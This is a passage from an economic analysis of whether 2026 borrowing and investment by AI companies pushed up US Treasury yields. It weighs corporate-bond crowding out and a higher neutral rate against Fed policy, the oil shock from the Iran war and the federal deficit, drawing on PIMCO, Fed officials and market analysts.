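In January, before most of the year's bonds had come to market, Slok asked in Apollo's *Growing IG Issuance Will Put Upward Pressure on Rates and Credit Spreads* (2026) who the marginal buyer of all this debt would be, meaning the investor who buys the last of the bonds. If that investor would otherwise have bought Treasuries, Treasury yields rise. If they would otherwise have bought mortgage bonds, mortgage spreads rise instead. Home buyers pay more in both cases, but the government pays more only in the first. Slok did not choose between the two and concluded that interest rates and credit spreads were both likely to come under upward pressure.

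Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, told AFP that an investor who might have bought a Treasury "might decide to buy Microsoft" instead, which raises the rate Washington pays. Amazon would be a better example, because Microsoft sold no new bonds. Anyone buying a Microsoft bond had to get it from another investor, who then had cash to put elsewhere, perhaps into Treasuries.

Investors who buy AI bonds can also put upward pressure on Treasury yields by hedging, even if they don't prefer those bonds to Treasuries. Suppose a bank buys $100 million of thirty-year Amazon bonds to earn the credit spread but doesn't want to bet on interest rates. With a duration of about 15, the bonds would lose around $15 million if Treasury yields rose by one percentage point. The bank can cancel that risk by selling $100 million of thirty-year Treasuries, borrowing them first if it owns none.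 It keeps the spread, and somebody else has to hold the Treasuries. BNY and TwentyFour Asset Management both describe this kind of hedging. It is probably the strongest part of the argument, because the bank has to sell Treasuries to earn the spread without the interest-rate risk.

Over twelve months, private investors abroad bought a net $390 billion of US corporate bonds and $329 billion of Treasury notes and bonds, according to Yardeni Research figures reported by Axios. This is some evidence of a switch from Treasuries to corporate bonds, but these investors added to their holdings of both, and the figures don't show what they would have bought if Amazon and Alphabet had borrowed less.

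Yulia Alekseeva, head of fixed income at MissionSquare Investments, told Axios not to expect a "full rotation" out of Treasuries into corporate bonds, because the corporate market is too small and institutions face limits on how much credit risk they can take. The index company MSCI adds that hyperscaler bonds now trade like ordinary corporate debt, which makes them a poorer replacement for Treasuries than when their spreads were tiny.

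### How far yields would have to rise

The Treasury has to finance the deficit at almost any yield, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called AI companies' borrowing "almost yield-agnostic". If neither will delay borrowing until yields fall, yields have to rise enough to persuade investors to hold more bonds. The size of that rise depends on how strongly investors respond to higher yields.

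Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose investors will hold an extra $100 billion of long bonds for every tenth of a percentage point that yields rise. If AI companies add $100 billion to what the Treasury is already selling, they raise yields by a tenth of a point. If investors would take an extra $500 billion for the same rise, the AI bonds add only 0.02 points. The four steps alone are not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

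Ed Yardeni, a veteran Wall Street economist, thinks the effect is already visible. He wrote in late August that so much corporate debt would normally force companies to pay a wider spread over Treasuries, but spreads had barely moved. He concluded that the market had adjusted through higher Treasury yields instead (Ma, 2026, *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt...*).

Steady spreads are consistent with Yardeni's explanation, but they don't favor it over the others. He would have seen the same steady spreads and higher Treasury yields if the war or the deficit had pushed up yields and AI bonds had had no effect. Spreads were also less steady for the AI companies themselves. TwentyFour estimates that hyperscalers' spreads widened by around 30 basis points in 2026, compared with a rise of about 40 in the thirty-year Treasury yield at the time it wrote.

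On March 10, the busiest day on record for US corporate bonds, companies sold more than $65 billion of investment-grade bonds, including $37 billion from Amazon. Ma (2026) reported in *U.S. debt is competing with a record supply of corporate bonds* that the ten-year Treasury yield rose as much as 6 basis points that day, to 4.16%, and that Deutsche Bank analysts thought the bond sales had contributed some of the upward pressure. This is weak evidence for a lasting effect on yields, because President Trump had just hinted that the war with Iran might soon end, which was also moving markets, and dealers often sell Treasuries for a few hours around a big deal and then buy them back.

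If AI bonds push up Treasury yields, the Treasury would still sell all its bonds, but at a higher yield. The successful Treasury auctions that skeptics sometimes cite are therefore mostly weak evidence against the argument. A thirty-year auction in February is a partial exception. It drew the strongest demand in the history of such sales, which suggests that investors had plenty of room to buy bonds at the start of the year. Later auctions were also going smoothly, according to research from the bank Julius Baer cited by Pound Sterling Live.

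### How strongly supporters put it

By August, many investors and analysts on Wall Street agreed that AI borrowing was playing a growing role in Treasury yields by straining the market's ability to absorb debt, according to *AI is driving up treasury yields* (2026), a Bloomberg story in National Mortgage News. The investment adviser Blaine Townsend made the same case to savers in October in Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher*. On November 24, the journalist Tarric Brooker wrote in MacroBusiness that technology companies' shift from cash to debt could have significant consequences for the world economy, under a headline stating that AI debt puts upward pressure on interest rates.

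Most supporters claim that AI borrowing is one cause among several.

| Who | When in 2026 | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Yardeni, Yardeni Research | August | AI is causing Treasury yields to rise through "classic" crowding out | Ma |
| Tony Rodriguez, Nuveen | August | Greater demand for capital is raising rates for everyone, worldwide | Axios |
| Yulia Alekseeva, MissionSquare | August | Corporate bonds compete directly with long Treasuries and add to the pressure on yields | Axios |
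| Blaine Townsend, investment adviser | October | AI debt adds to pressure that the deficit already creates | Kiplinger |
| Reuters | June | AI is partly behind the rise in yields; the Fed, inflation and deficits matter more | Reuters |
| TwentyFour Asset Management | Late summer | AI bonds add to the pressure but are not its source | TwentyFour Asset Management |
| BNY | Late summer | AI bonds "may be modestly" affecting demand for long Treasuries | BNY |

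TwentyFour and BNY explain the mechanism in the most detail and are among the most cautious about the size of its effect. TwentyFour gives more weight to the deficit, persistent inflation and Japanese investors, who need fewer Treasuries now that they can earn enough at home.

### Kevin Warsh's three reasons

The argument's most prominent supporter is Fed chair Warsh. At the September 16 press conference, a reporter asked him why the ten-year yield had risen. According to Roytburg, Warsh said that the economy had strengthened over the year, and that the war with Iran was affecting both the price of crude oil and the gap between crude and refined products such as diesel. He also said that hyperscalers were raising money in the market, and that this competition for capital "partly explains" the increase. He added that the list wasn't exhaustive.

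Roytburg does not estimate how much each reason contributed. Campbell's *After Fed rate hike, Warsh casts rising yields as sign of strength* (2026) emphasizes the growing economy. Warsh had also mentioned the money "pouring into AI-related infrastructure" in an August speech at Jackson Hole, but there he was describing the potential for faster growth.

Warsh left out the federal deficit and did not address a question about it, though Roytburg describes the deficit as the explanation most bond investors give for higher long-term yields. Three weeks earlier, the economist Robin Brooks had argued in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026) that blaming AI is popular in Washington because it distracts from the deficit. Warsh has a less cynical reason for leaving it out, since he believes the Fed should leave taxes and spending to Congress. Because his list omits the deficit, it doesn't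 show how AI borrowing compares with government borrowing.

His phrase "competition for capital" is also broader than the argument about bonds. It could mean that Amazon's bonds draw buyers away from Treasuries, or that an investment boom raises interest rates across the economy. The second could happen even if Amazon paid for all its investment from profits.

### Why it is called reverse crowding out

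In the textbook account of crowding out, heavy government borrowing to fund a deficit raises interest rates, and some companies give up on factories that would have been profitable at lower rates. For years this was a standard warning about the US national debt, which has now reached $40 trillion. In 2026 people began to worry that companies were making the government's borrowing more expensive, which Jurrien Timmer of the fund manager Fidelity called "reverse crowding out".

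The reversal is only partial. A company can respond to higher rates by cancelling a factory, but the Treasury still has to fund the deficit, so it borrows as much as before and pays more interest. Any drop in borrowing is likely to come from others, such as families who put off buying a house.

Higher Treasury yields can also lead to further increases. Each extra tenth of a percentage point on $40 trillion of debt would cost the government about $40 billion a year once it had refinanced all of the debt at the higher rate. It would have to borrow more to pay that interest, which could push yields up again. Axios contrasts the current situation with the railroad boom of the late 1800s, when investors also rushed to buy a new industry's bonds. The government was then cutting its borrowing after the Civil War, which left investors with more money to lend to the railroads.

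### What the argument has to show

For AI bonds to explain a meaningful part of the rise in Treasury yields, AI companies must have added enough long-term debt to be significant relative to the Treasury's own sales, measured in ten-year equivalents. Investors must also have bought the bonds in place of Treasuries, or sold Treasuries to hedge them, on a similar scale. Long-term Treasury yields should have risen more than short-term ones, mostly through the term premium, and the rise should have come when AI companies were selling the most long-term bonds or when investors learned that more were coming.

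## The argument that AI investment raises rates however it is financed

Many economists think that building data centers itself pushes interest rates up, and that it would have done so even if Amazon had paid for every data center out of profits and sold no bonds.

### How investment moves the neutral rate

A data center takes electricians, steel and chips that could have gone into houses, factories or consumer goods. In an economy with few idle workers, someone else has to use less, whether households that spend less of their income or other companies that put off their own projects. Higher interest rates help bring this about by rewarding saving and making the weakest projects unprofitable. When companies want to invest more than people want to save, rates rise until the two amounts match. If some of the saving comes from abroad, rates rise less in the United States but also rise in other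 countries.

Economists describe the result using the neutral rate, or r-star, the short-term interest rate after inflation that neither speeds up nor slows the economy. Suppose the Fed's rate is 4% and inflation is 2.5%, so the real rate is 1.5%. If the neutral rate is 1%, the Fed is slowing the economy. If a surge in investment raises the neutral rate to 2%, the same 4% speeds the economy up, and the Fed will have to raise its rate to keep inflation down. Investors who expect this will want a higher yield on ten-year Treasuries immediately, even if no company has sold a bond.

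In October 2025, before most of the giant bond sales, Minneapolis Fed president Neel Kashkari said that investment in data centers would tend to drive borrowing costs higher even if the Fed cut its own rate, according to Reuters' *Fed's Kashkari says he's skeptical AI is replacing workers* (2025). Fed governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the neutral rate, or r-star, by increasing investment and reducing household saving. In a February 2026 speech that Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) quote in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Barr said he had raised his long-term estimate of r-star "modestly" the year before because of higher productivity. In October 2026, Johanna Chua, Citi's head of emerging-market economics, said on the bank's podcast that central banks were coming to recognize a jump in demand for capital from AI, and that it was putting upward pressure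 on r-star, as 董 reports.

### One set of data centers, paid for in two ways

A company that owns $100 billion of Treasury bills, which are government debts due within a year, could sell them to pay for $100 billion of data centers. Or it could keep the bills and sell $100 billion of new thirty-year bonds.

| | Company sells its Treasury bills | Company sells thirty-year bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on data centers | $100 billion | $100 billion |
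| Cash that investors hand over | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Change in the company's financial assets minus its debts | −$100 billion | −$100 billion |
| What investors hold afterwards | $100 billion more in Treasury bills | $100 billion more in thirty-year bonds |
| Interest-rate risk added, in ten-year equivalents | About $3 billion | About $190 billion |

The builders need the same workers and materials either way, and investors have to find the same $100 billion. The claim on saving is identical. What differs is the maturity of the debt that investors are left holding. (The last row assumes bills with three months to run and uses durations of 8 for a ten-year note and 15 for a thirty-year bond.)

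After the data centers were finished, the company could move from the first case to the second by selling thirty-year bonds and buying back its bills. This would use no more saving, but investors would hold almost $190 billion more interest-rate risk, in ten-year equivalents. Only that swap can raise the term premium in the way the bond argument describes.

If investment is what raised rates, it is therefore misleading to blame debt. The hyperscalers' bond sales jumped in 2025 partly because the companies had begun to borrow for things they used to buy with cash, and their use of saving grew by much less. When a company borrows to buy another company, as with Skydance's bonds, the seller's shareholders receive the money and can lend it again, so the deal adds to long-term debt without using up any saving.

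Borrowing still matters to the investment argument because, without a bond market, the companies would have had to sell more shares or build less. If they had built less, rates would have been lower.

### How much investment has risen

Forecasters expect the five largest investors in AI data centers to spend almost $1 trillion in 2027, up from $200 billion in 2024, according to the Minneapolis Fed article *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026). Yet total US private investment, about $5.5 trillion, has stayed roughly flat as a share of the economy since 2018 because housebuilding has shrunk. Minneapolis Fed economist Alisdair McKay told Horwich that one would expect an opportunity like AI to increase total investment, "but we have not done that in the aggregate."

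This is a problem for the argument but doesn't refute it. If people save about the same amount whatever the interest rate, total investment can't rise much, however keen companies are to build. An AI boom would then lead to higher rates and fewer new houses, which is roughly what has happened. But the Fed was already keeping rates high to fight inflation, and high rates hold back housebuilding whatever causes them, so flat investment and weak housing fit both explanations.

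Research on government deficits gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be, because a deficit also uses up saving. Christensen and Rudebusch cite a 2009 study by the economist Thomas Laubach, which found that adding 1% of GDP to the projected deficit raised long-term real rates by about 25 basis points. They also cite a later survey of research that puts the effect at only 1 to 6 basis points. AI investment of $1 trillion would be about 3% of GDP, according to Duprey (2026), in *The $1 Trillion AI Spending Boom*, whereas $200 billion was about 0.7% of GDP in 2024. That is an increase of 2.3 percentage points:

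Laubach: 2.3 × 25 ≈ 58 basis points

Later survey: 2.3 × 1 to 6 ≈ 2 to 14 basis points

Even 58 basis points is probably too high an estimate of AI's share of the ten-year yield's rise of about 100 basis points, because investors knew about much of the spending before 2026 began and the fall in housebuilding freed some saving for other uses. The deficit studies also measure the effects of lasting increases in deficits, whereas data-center construction may slow after a few years.

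Cristina Arellano, another Minneapolis Fed economist, gives a further reason to expect a modest effect. She told Horwich that the neutral rate depends more on consumption growth than on output growth. The technology sector makes up about 15% of US output but only 7% of consumption. She still thinks AI raises the neutral rate in the short and medium run.

### Why people who expect to be richer save less

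Interest rates could also rise before anyone builds anything, if people expect AI to make them richer. Someone who expects a much higher income in ten years has less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If enough people feel this way, lenders become scarce and real rates go up. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply this idea to AI using a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

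real rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth)

Impatience is the extra interest people want just for waiting. Aversion to uneven consumption measures how much they dislike having little now and plenty later. Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1% and aversion at 1. If consumption per person grows 1% a year, the real rate is 2%, close to what rich countries have today. If AI raises growth to 30% a year, the real rate is 31%.

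The second result seems less strange when applied to one person. Someone who spends $100,000 this year and expects to spend $130,000 next year will value an extra dollar less next year. If their aversion is 1, a dollar now is worth as much to them as $1.30 next year, so they won't lend it for less than 30% interest, plus a little for impatience.

The formula can matter in 2026 even if nobody expects 30% growth. With an aversion of 1, the ten-year real rate rises by one percentage point if investors raise their forecast of annual growth over the next decade by one point. That would be about as large as the whole rise in the Treasury yield since February, but it is a big revision, because investors would have to expect the economy in 2036 to be about 10% larger than they had expected before. Economists disagree about the size of the aversion. Chow and colleagues describe a range of 0.5 to 5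 as usual, so one extra point of growth could add anything from half a point to five points to the real rate.

Some evidence supports the link. Chow and colleagues found that higher yields on inflation-linked government bonds in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada were usually followed by faster economic growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These bonds have existed for only a few decades, so the periods overlap heavily and provide few independent cases. Chow and colleagues also used forecasts from 89 countries and found that real rates are higher when forecasters expect faster growth.

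Chow and colleagues add that fear of human extinction from AI would also raise rates, since people who doubt they have a future would save less. But they say rates need not rise if people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbors', or if AI leads to new products so desirable that an extra dollar stays just as valuable to people as they get richer.

McKay doubts that households are behaving this way. He told Horwich that few people connect a richer economy with being richer themselves. But Chow and colleagues point out that rates will still rise if financial markets look ahead and households don't, so the formula can hold even if McKay is right. Higher share prices can also reduce saving, even if nobody is thinking about AI. The S&P 500 rose 80% between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and late July 2026, and McKay estimates that people spend about 3 cents a year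 of each extra dollar of stock wealth. By his rough calculation, this adds 0.5% to 1% of GDP to consumption each year.

### What happened to yields when new models came out

If investors think AI will bring faster growth, real interest rates should rise when an AI company releases a model that is better than they expected. In the studies so far, real rates have fallen instead. The fund manager PIMCO looked at a long-run real rate (the five-year rate that investors expect to start in five years) on 43 days when leading AI companies released important models. The changes on those days added up to a fall of about one percentage point, although the rate rose by about one point overall after January 2023.

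Christensen and Rudebusch used four statistical models to estimate the neutral rate from bond prices. Their estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points across the three-day periods around AI releases, although they had risen by about a percentage point or more from their lows in 2020 and 2021. Most of that increase happened between 2021 and 2023, before the largest AI spending began.

PIMCO suggests two reasons: AI may make people worry about their jobs and save more as a precaution, or it may raise future tax revenue and make government bonds look safer. Americans aren't saving more, though. Horwich notes that the personal saving rate is close to its historical low. Uncertainty about the whole economy would also have to be enormous to matter in the simplest version of the formula. With an aversion of 1, the standard deviation of annual growth would have to be about 14 percentage points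 to cancel out one extra point of expected growth. The risk to one person's job is much larger than that, and models that include such risks can give a very different answer. In one such model, described in an abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to almost zero.

These studies are good evidence against the claim that expected growth has already raised rates. In a March 2026 interview, Halperin himself discussed why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth weren't yet showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). The studies are much weaker evidence about demand for saving, because a model release shows what AI can do, not how much Amazon plans to build. Studying the days when hyperscalers announce their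 spending plans would be a better test. Christensen and Rudebusch's data also stop in September 2025, before the rise in yields that people are arguing about.

### Whether productivity will bring rates down

Warsh expects AI to be "structurally disinflationary", meaning it will keep lowering costs and so restrain prices. If companies can produce more with the same workers, the economy can grow quickly without inflation, and the Fed can set a lower rate than it otherwise would. Horwich cites some support for this from Europe, where researchers found lower inflation in industries in which more companies had adopted AI.

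Inflation can fall while the neutral rate rises. Over many years, the Fed's rate has to average roughly the neutral rate plus inflation. If the Fed meets its 2% target, falling costs can lower its rate only temporarily unless the neutral rate also falls. Warsh's argument therefore holds only if costs keep falling for a long time or the neutral rate falls, but most economists expect faster productivity growth to raise the neutral rate.

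The more immediate reply is that the spending comes before the productivity gains. In a standard economic model described in the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?*, households and companies hear that AI will raise productivity in a year's time and immediately start spending more. Inflation rises, so the Fed raises its rate. Once the productivity gains arrive, companies can produce more, inflation falls and the Fed can cut its rate.

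By most accounts the United States is still in the first stage. Fed governor Lisa Cook has pointed to signs that AI investment is raising prices for chips, software and construction labor, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). In November the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, warned that AI investment was adding to demand and inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026). Even Warsh has said that AI spending will "increase measured prices" over the next year, according to the financial news outlet Blockworks. McKay adds that the early productivity gains from AI are unlikely to make data centers easier to build.

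Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, thinks the right policy depends on whether people see the boom coming. In Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026), he contrasts 1995, when few people had noticed the faster productivity growth, with 1999, when everyone was celebrating it and stock prices reflected it. An expected boom calls for more caution about inflation because people spend the gains early. 2026 looks much more like 1999 by that test.

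Supporters of lower rates often cite the 1990s, when the Fed under Alan Greenspan let a productivity boom continue. The economics newsletter The Overshoot replies that interest rates were meaningfully higher then, although inflation was lower, so copying Greenspan would mean raising rates. It adds that a cynic might suspect the Fed created its new task force on "productivity and jobs" to fill it with people who favor the Greenspan approach.

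Timing explains the Fed's rate better than it explains the ten-year yield, which depends on average short-term rates over a decade. Suppose investors expect AI to add one percentage point to the Fed's rate for three years and then to take 0.4 points off it for seven. The two-year yield would rise by one point, but the ten-year yield would barely move because the two effects nearly cancel out over ten years. For AI investment to account for much of the rise in the ten-year yield, investors must expect the building boom, or the faster growth that follows it, to keep rates high for most of the next ten years.

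## The argument that the Fed, oil prices and the deficit explain the rise

Higher yields may have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve AI. The war with Iran, which began on February 28, drove up energy prices. Inflation picked up, and investors began to expect the Fed to raise its rate. Meanwhile, the federal government kept borrowing about $2 trillion a year. If this explanation is right, Treasury yields would have risen about as much without any data center construction.

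### PIMCO's breakdown of the ten-year yield

The fund manager PIMCO published the most detailed version of this case around June 1. Its credit strategist Karoui, in *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, wrote that the role of AI debt in the rise in long-term Treasury yields "appears overstated". He measured the change in the ten-year yield from February 27, the last business day before the war, to May 27, and split it in two:

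51 basis points = 38 from higher expected short-term rates + 13 from a higher term premium

The split comes from a statistical model by Christensen and Rudebusch. Models of this kind summarize Treasury yields across all maturities with a few factors, such as their general level and the gap between long and short yields. They then forecast short-term rates from how those factors moved in the past. The term premium is the part of the ten-year yield that the forecast doesn't explain.

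Karoui's figures are a serious problem for the argument about AI bonds, which are supposed to raise yields mainly through the term premium. By those figures, the bonds can't have added more than 13 basis points through the term premium by late May, and they could have added that much only if the deficit and nervousness about the war added nothing. This limit depends on the model's accuracy, though, and estimates of the term premium differ widely.

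Karoui also looked at how much interest-rate risk investors were already carrying, using the average duration of two Bloomberg indexes, one covering all types of US investment-grade bonds and the other only company bonds. Both durations were well below their post-pandemic peaks, so he concluded that the market had not yet had to absorb the full effect of AI companies' long-term borrowing.

That is weaker evidence than it looks, because average duration can fall while total interest-rate risk rises. If yields rise by one percentage point, $20 trillion of bonds with a duration of 7 lose about $1.4 trillion, while $30 trillion of bonds with a duration of 6 lose about $1.8 trillion. Duration also falls when yields rise, even if borrowers keep selling the same kinds of bonds.

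His figures on who was selling long bonds are more useful. By May 27 hyperscalers had sold about $32 billion of thirty-year bonds in dollars, more than 30% of all investment-grade company bonds of that length. They had also sold about $21 billion of ten-year bonds, or 13% of the total. (The property news site GlobeSt mistakenly describes these as shares of Treasury supply.) Thirty-year bonds made up less than 10% of what other companies sold, the lowest share in several years. Hyperscalers were therefore partly replacing other borrowers, and the total supply of long company bonds grew by less than their own sales did.

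Karoui wrote that AI debt might eventually raise the premiums investors demand for risk, but that the change would take years and would not override the ordinary effects of growth, inflation and Fed policy in the meantime. Some of the borrowing had certainly not happened yet. The rating agency Moody's estimated in February that the big technology companies had signed leases worth $662 billion for projects that had not begun, GlobeSt reports, and someone has to finance those buildings even if the tenants don't.

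The dates limit how much the breakdown can prove. The ten-year yield rose by about 130 basis points from late February to its peak in early October, and Karoui's breakdown covers only 51 of them, or about two-fifths. Nvidia and SpaceX sold a combined $50 billion of bonds later in June, and by mid-August AI borrowing was far above Wall Street's forecasts, according to National Mortgage News. Starting on February 27 also doesn't fully separate the war's effect from AI's, because Amazon sold $37 billion of bonds on March 10, less than two weeks after the fighting began.

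PIMCO also has a commercial interest in this argument. In his note, Karoui tells investors that higher yields have made bonds more attractive and that Treasuries still protect a portfolio when growth slows. That advice is easier to give if the rise in yields is temporary. However, his breakdown uses a published model from outside the firm, so others can check it.

### The war, inflation and the Fed's rate

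Higher oil prices raise more than the cost of gasoline because so many industries use oil. GlobeSt describes energy costs passing into construction, agriculture, transportation and retail. Central banks often try to ignore an oil shock because a single jump in prices pushes up inflation for about a year and then drops out of the figures. That was harder for the Fed in 2026 because inflation had already been above its target for about five years when the war began. If people get used to high inflation, they may build it into wages and prices, which can make a temporary increase last. According to Fortune (2026), a strong economy was also pushing inflation up.

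The website Advisor Perspectives (2026) republishes PIMCO's commentaries, which track what investors expected the Fed to do. The first row below dates from May 21, and the others come from Advisor Perspectives in later months.

| When in 2026 | What market prices implied | PIMCO's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| May | A rate increase in 2027 | No increase in 2027 |
| July | About a one-in-three chance of an increase that month | No change through the end of 2026 |
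| Late August | About a 60% chance of an increase in September, and about 60 basis points of increases by mid-2027 | Not given |
| Late September, after the first increase | More increases | One or two more quarter-point increases by early 2027 |

PIMCO and the market both underestimated the Fed, which makes the explanation more convincing, because yields move when investors change their forecasts.

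In August, employment was weaker than forecasters expected and inflation was lower, which would normally bring yields down. But Warsh said at Jackson Hole that if underlying inflation was not falling clearly and fast enough, "we have work to do". Investors then saw a September rate increase as more likely. Treasury yields rose between the Fed's July and September meetings, so investors seem to have paid more attention to the Fed's intentions than to a month of softer data.

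Oil alone has trouble explaining how much the ten-year yield rose. In Karoui's breakdown, investors raised their forecast of the average short-term rate over ten years by 0.38 percentage points. The average would change by that much if the Fed kept its rate one point higher for almost four years and then returned to the old path:

1 point × 3.8 years ÷ 10 years = 0.38 points

That is a long time for the Fed to respond to a temporary jump in energy prices. In May, market prices implied only that the Fed would raise its rate the following year. Expectations had shifted by more than that increase, though, because some Fed officials had been arguing for cuts. Either investors expected inflation to last well beyond the war, or they thought the economy could now bear higher interest rates, or the model counted some of the term premium as expectations of Fed rates.

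Seven months into the war, PIMCO observed that oil prices had behaved much as they did in earlier geopolitical shocks, but Treasury yields had risen notably more than in those shocks. Something other than oil must therefore have been different this time. Possible explanations include the Fed's long struggle with inflation, the deficit and AI investment.

Another difficulty with this argument is that the Fed's preferred measure of inflation leaves out food and energy, so oil affects it only indirectly, for example when airlines raise fares to cover fuel. PIMCO noted in the summer that this core measure was still above target. Higher chip and software prices, which Fed governor Cook has linked to AI investment, can raise it directly.

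Investors' inflation expectations also seem at first to count against the oil explanation. In *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market*, Barclays strategist Jonathan Hill said that long-term inflation expectations usually rise sharply in an inflation scare. This time they stayed fairly steady while real yields (yields after subtracting expected inflation) rose, which he said was consistent with an AI investment boom. In August, PIMCO also found that the rise was mostly in real yields.

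But an oil shock can produce the same pattern if investors trust the Fed to bring inflation back to 2% by keeping its rate high for several years. Their ten-year inflation forecast then hardly changes, but they expect higher short-term rates, so real yields rise. Hill's evidence counts against a simple fear of inflation as the cause of the rise, but it doesn't show whether the Fed would be fighting inflation from expensive oil or from AI spending.

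### The federal deficit

Many bond investors think government borrowing matters more than the war or AI. Labia (2026), in *When do bond yields become too high?*, puts the "relentless rise of government debt" first among the forces that will shape the world economy. PIMCO, in its August article, calls rising government debt central to investors' worries. The deficit usually shrinks when the economy is strong, because people pay more tax and fewer need benefits. PIMCO points out that the US deficit has instead risen sharply in a strong economy, and it sees little willingness to cut spending or raise taxes in any rich country.

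Kuttner (2026), in *How the Cost of Money Spikes Inflation*, puts the annual deficit at around 6% of GDP and GDP at about $33 trillion, which makes the deficit roughly $2 trillion. To cover it, the Treasury has to sell about that much more debt than it repays. The largest total for AI-related debt in 2026 is $599 billion, less than a third of the deficit, even though that total is global and doesn't subtract repayments.

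Investors already own the existing Treasury debt and only have to find room each year for new debt, so AI debt is better compared with the $2 trillion of new federal borrowing. It is smaller than that, but far from trivial. A podcast host in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* made a comparison more favorable to the skeptics, asking whether a few hundred billion dollars of AI debt could really upset a Treasury market of almost $32 trillion.

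Yields rose in other countries as well. By August, thirty-year yields had reached their highest level since 2011 in Germany and since the global financial crisis in France, while Japan's ten-year yield was the highest in three decades. Energy prices and government deficits can explain this more easily than American companies' bonds can. Hyperscalers have borrowed in euros, pounds, yen, Canadian dollars and Swiss francs, but the $71 billion that Amazon and Alphabet raised outside the dollar is small next to what those governments borrow. The increases abroad don't rule out an effect from US corporate borrowing, because investors move money between countries and a higher US yield tends to raise yields elsewhere.

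The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes the budget for Congress, has a rule of thumb for how much federal debt matters. It estimates that long-term interest rates rise by about 2 basis points for each percentage point that debt adds to its ratio to GDP. Suppose the debt starts at $32 trillion, the government borrows another $2 trillion, and GDP grows by 5% in dollar terms, from $33 trillion to about $34.7 trillion:

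Debt before: $32 trillion ÷ $33 trillion ≈ 97% of GDP

Debt after: $34 trillion ÷ $34.7 trillion ≈ 98% of GDP

Effect on yields: about 1 point × 2 basis points ≈ 2 basis points

A year of very large deficits therefore adds about 2 basis points to long-term rates. For the debt to explain a rise of 100 basis points, it would have to be 50 percentage points of GDP, or more than $16 trillion, higher than investors had expected in February, and no change to the budget in 2026 was that large.

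The deficit better explains why yields are high than why they rose, because it was already large in the year to February 2026, when the ten-year yield fell from 4.42% to about 4%. Labia notes that people have been predicting a debt crisis since the 1970s and that none has come.

Supporters of the deficit explanation can reply that the CBO's rule averages over decades in which investors mostly trusted the government to pay its debts without high inflation. If that trust weakened in 2026, yields could rise much faster than the rule implies. PIMCO expects investors to have periods of worry like this about government debt, rather than a sudden crisis. In August the Treasury said it would at least double its planned purchases of its own ten- to thirty-year bonds. It has to pay for those purchases by selling other debt, so they shorten the average maturity of the government's debt without reducing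 the total. The announcement suggests that officials, too, thought investors were struggling to absorb long-term bonds, but it doesn't show whether the government or AI companies caused the problem.

The CBO's rule also gives a rough check on AI borrowing, if company debt affects yields in the same way as federal debt. The $599 billion is about 1.8% of US GDP, which would add less than 4 basis points. But investors look ahead. PIMCO's chief executive, Emmanuel Roman, said in November that AI financing could reach about $10 trillion over five years, according to 钛媒体's *PIMCO首席执行官：与AI相关的融资规模未来五年可能增至约10万亿美元，达到过度水平* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site. If GDP keeps growing by 5% a year, that would be about 24% of GDP in five years' time:

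24 points × 2 basis points ≈ 48 basis points

This estimate is probably too high, since some of the $10 trillion may come from selling shares, and investors knew about part of it before 2026. Still, it is more than ten times the effect of the debt already sold. The bonds investors expect AI companies to sell may therefore affect Treasury yields more than those already sold.

### How PIMCO's view changed after June

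Over the summer, PIMCO gave a little more weight to AI borrowing. In its August article, it listed AI bonds among the causes of the rise in thirty-year yields, though still not as the main cause, and wrote that there were now enough of them to compete with government bonds for investors' money. It also reported that the term premium had increased, and expected the increase to last unless the economy weakened unexpectedly.

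According to the same article, the ten-year yield was still inside the 3.75% to 4.75% range that PIMCO had used as a guide for several years. PIMCO thought softer economic data and the Treasury's purchases would help keep it there. The yield passed 5% about a month later.

On September 23, Karoui published a more direct test. 钛媒体's *Pimco：几无证据显示AI发债会对美国国债产生直接排挤效应* reports that he identified six AI bond sales over the previous year that investors hadn't fully priced in. He inferred this from unusually large falls in the prices of the companies' existing bonds around the announcements. If AI bonds crowd out Treasuries, Treasury prices should have fallen too.

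Karoui found very little evidence that a glut of bonds had affected Treasury yields, the term premium or swap spreads, which compare Treasury yields with the fixed rates on interest-rate swaps. A glut that lowers demand for Treasuries in particular should raise their yields relative to swap rates.

This is better evidence than the June breakdown because it covers the moments when investors learned about new AI debt, but six deals is a small sample. If the ten-year yield typically moves by 6 basis points a day for unrelated reasons, the average over six separate days could easily be off by 5 basis points in either direction. An effect of 4 basis points per deal would be hard to distinguish from chance, yet six such deals would add 24 basis points if the effects lasted. The test makes a large immediate effect unlikely, but it can't rule out a modest one or an effect that built up gradually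 as investors raised their forecasts of AI borrowing.

In the same note, Karoui accepted that AI investment could raise real interest rates through saving and investment, regardless of who sells the bonds. PIMCO had been more doubtful in July. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), its commentary that month found little support in the existing evidence for the idea that faster growth from AI raises the neutral rate.

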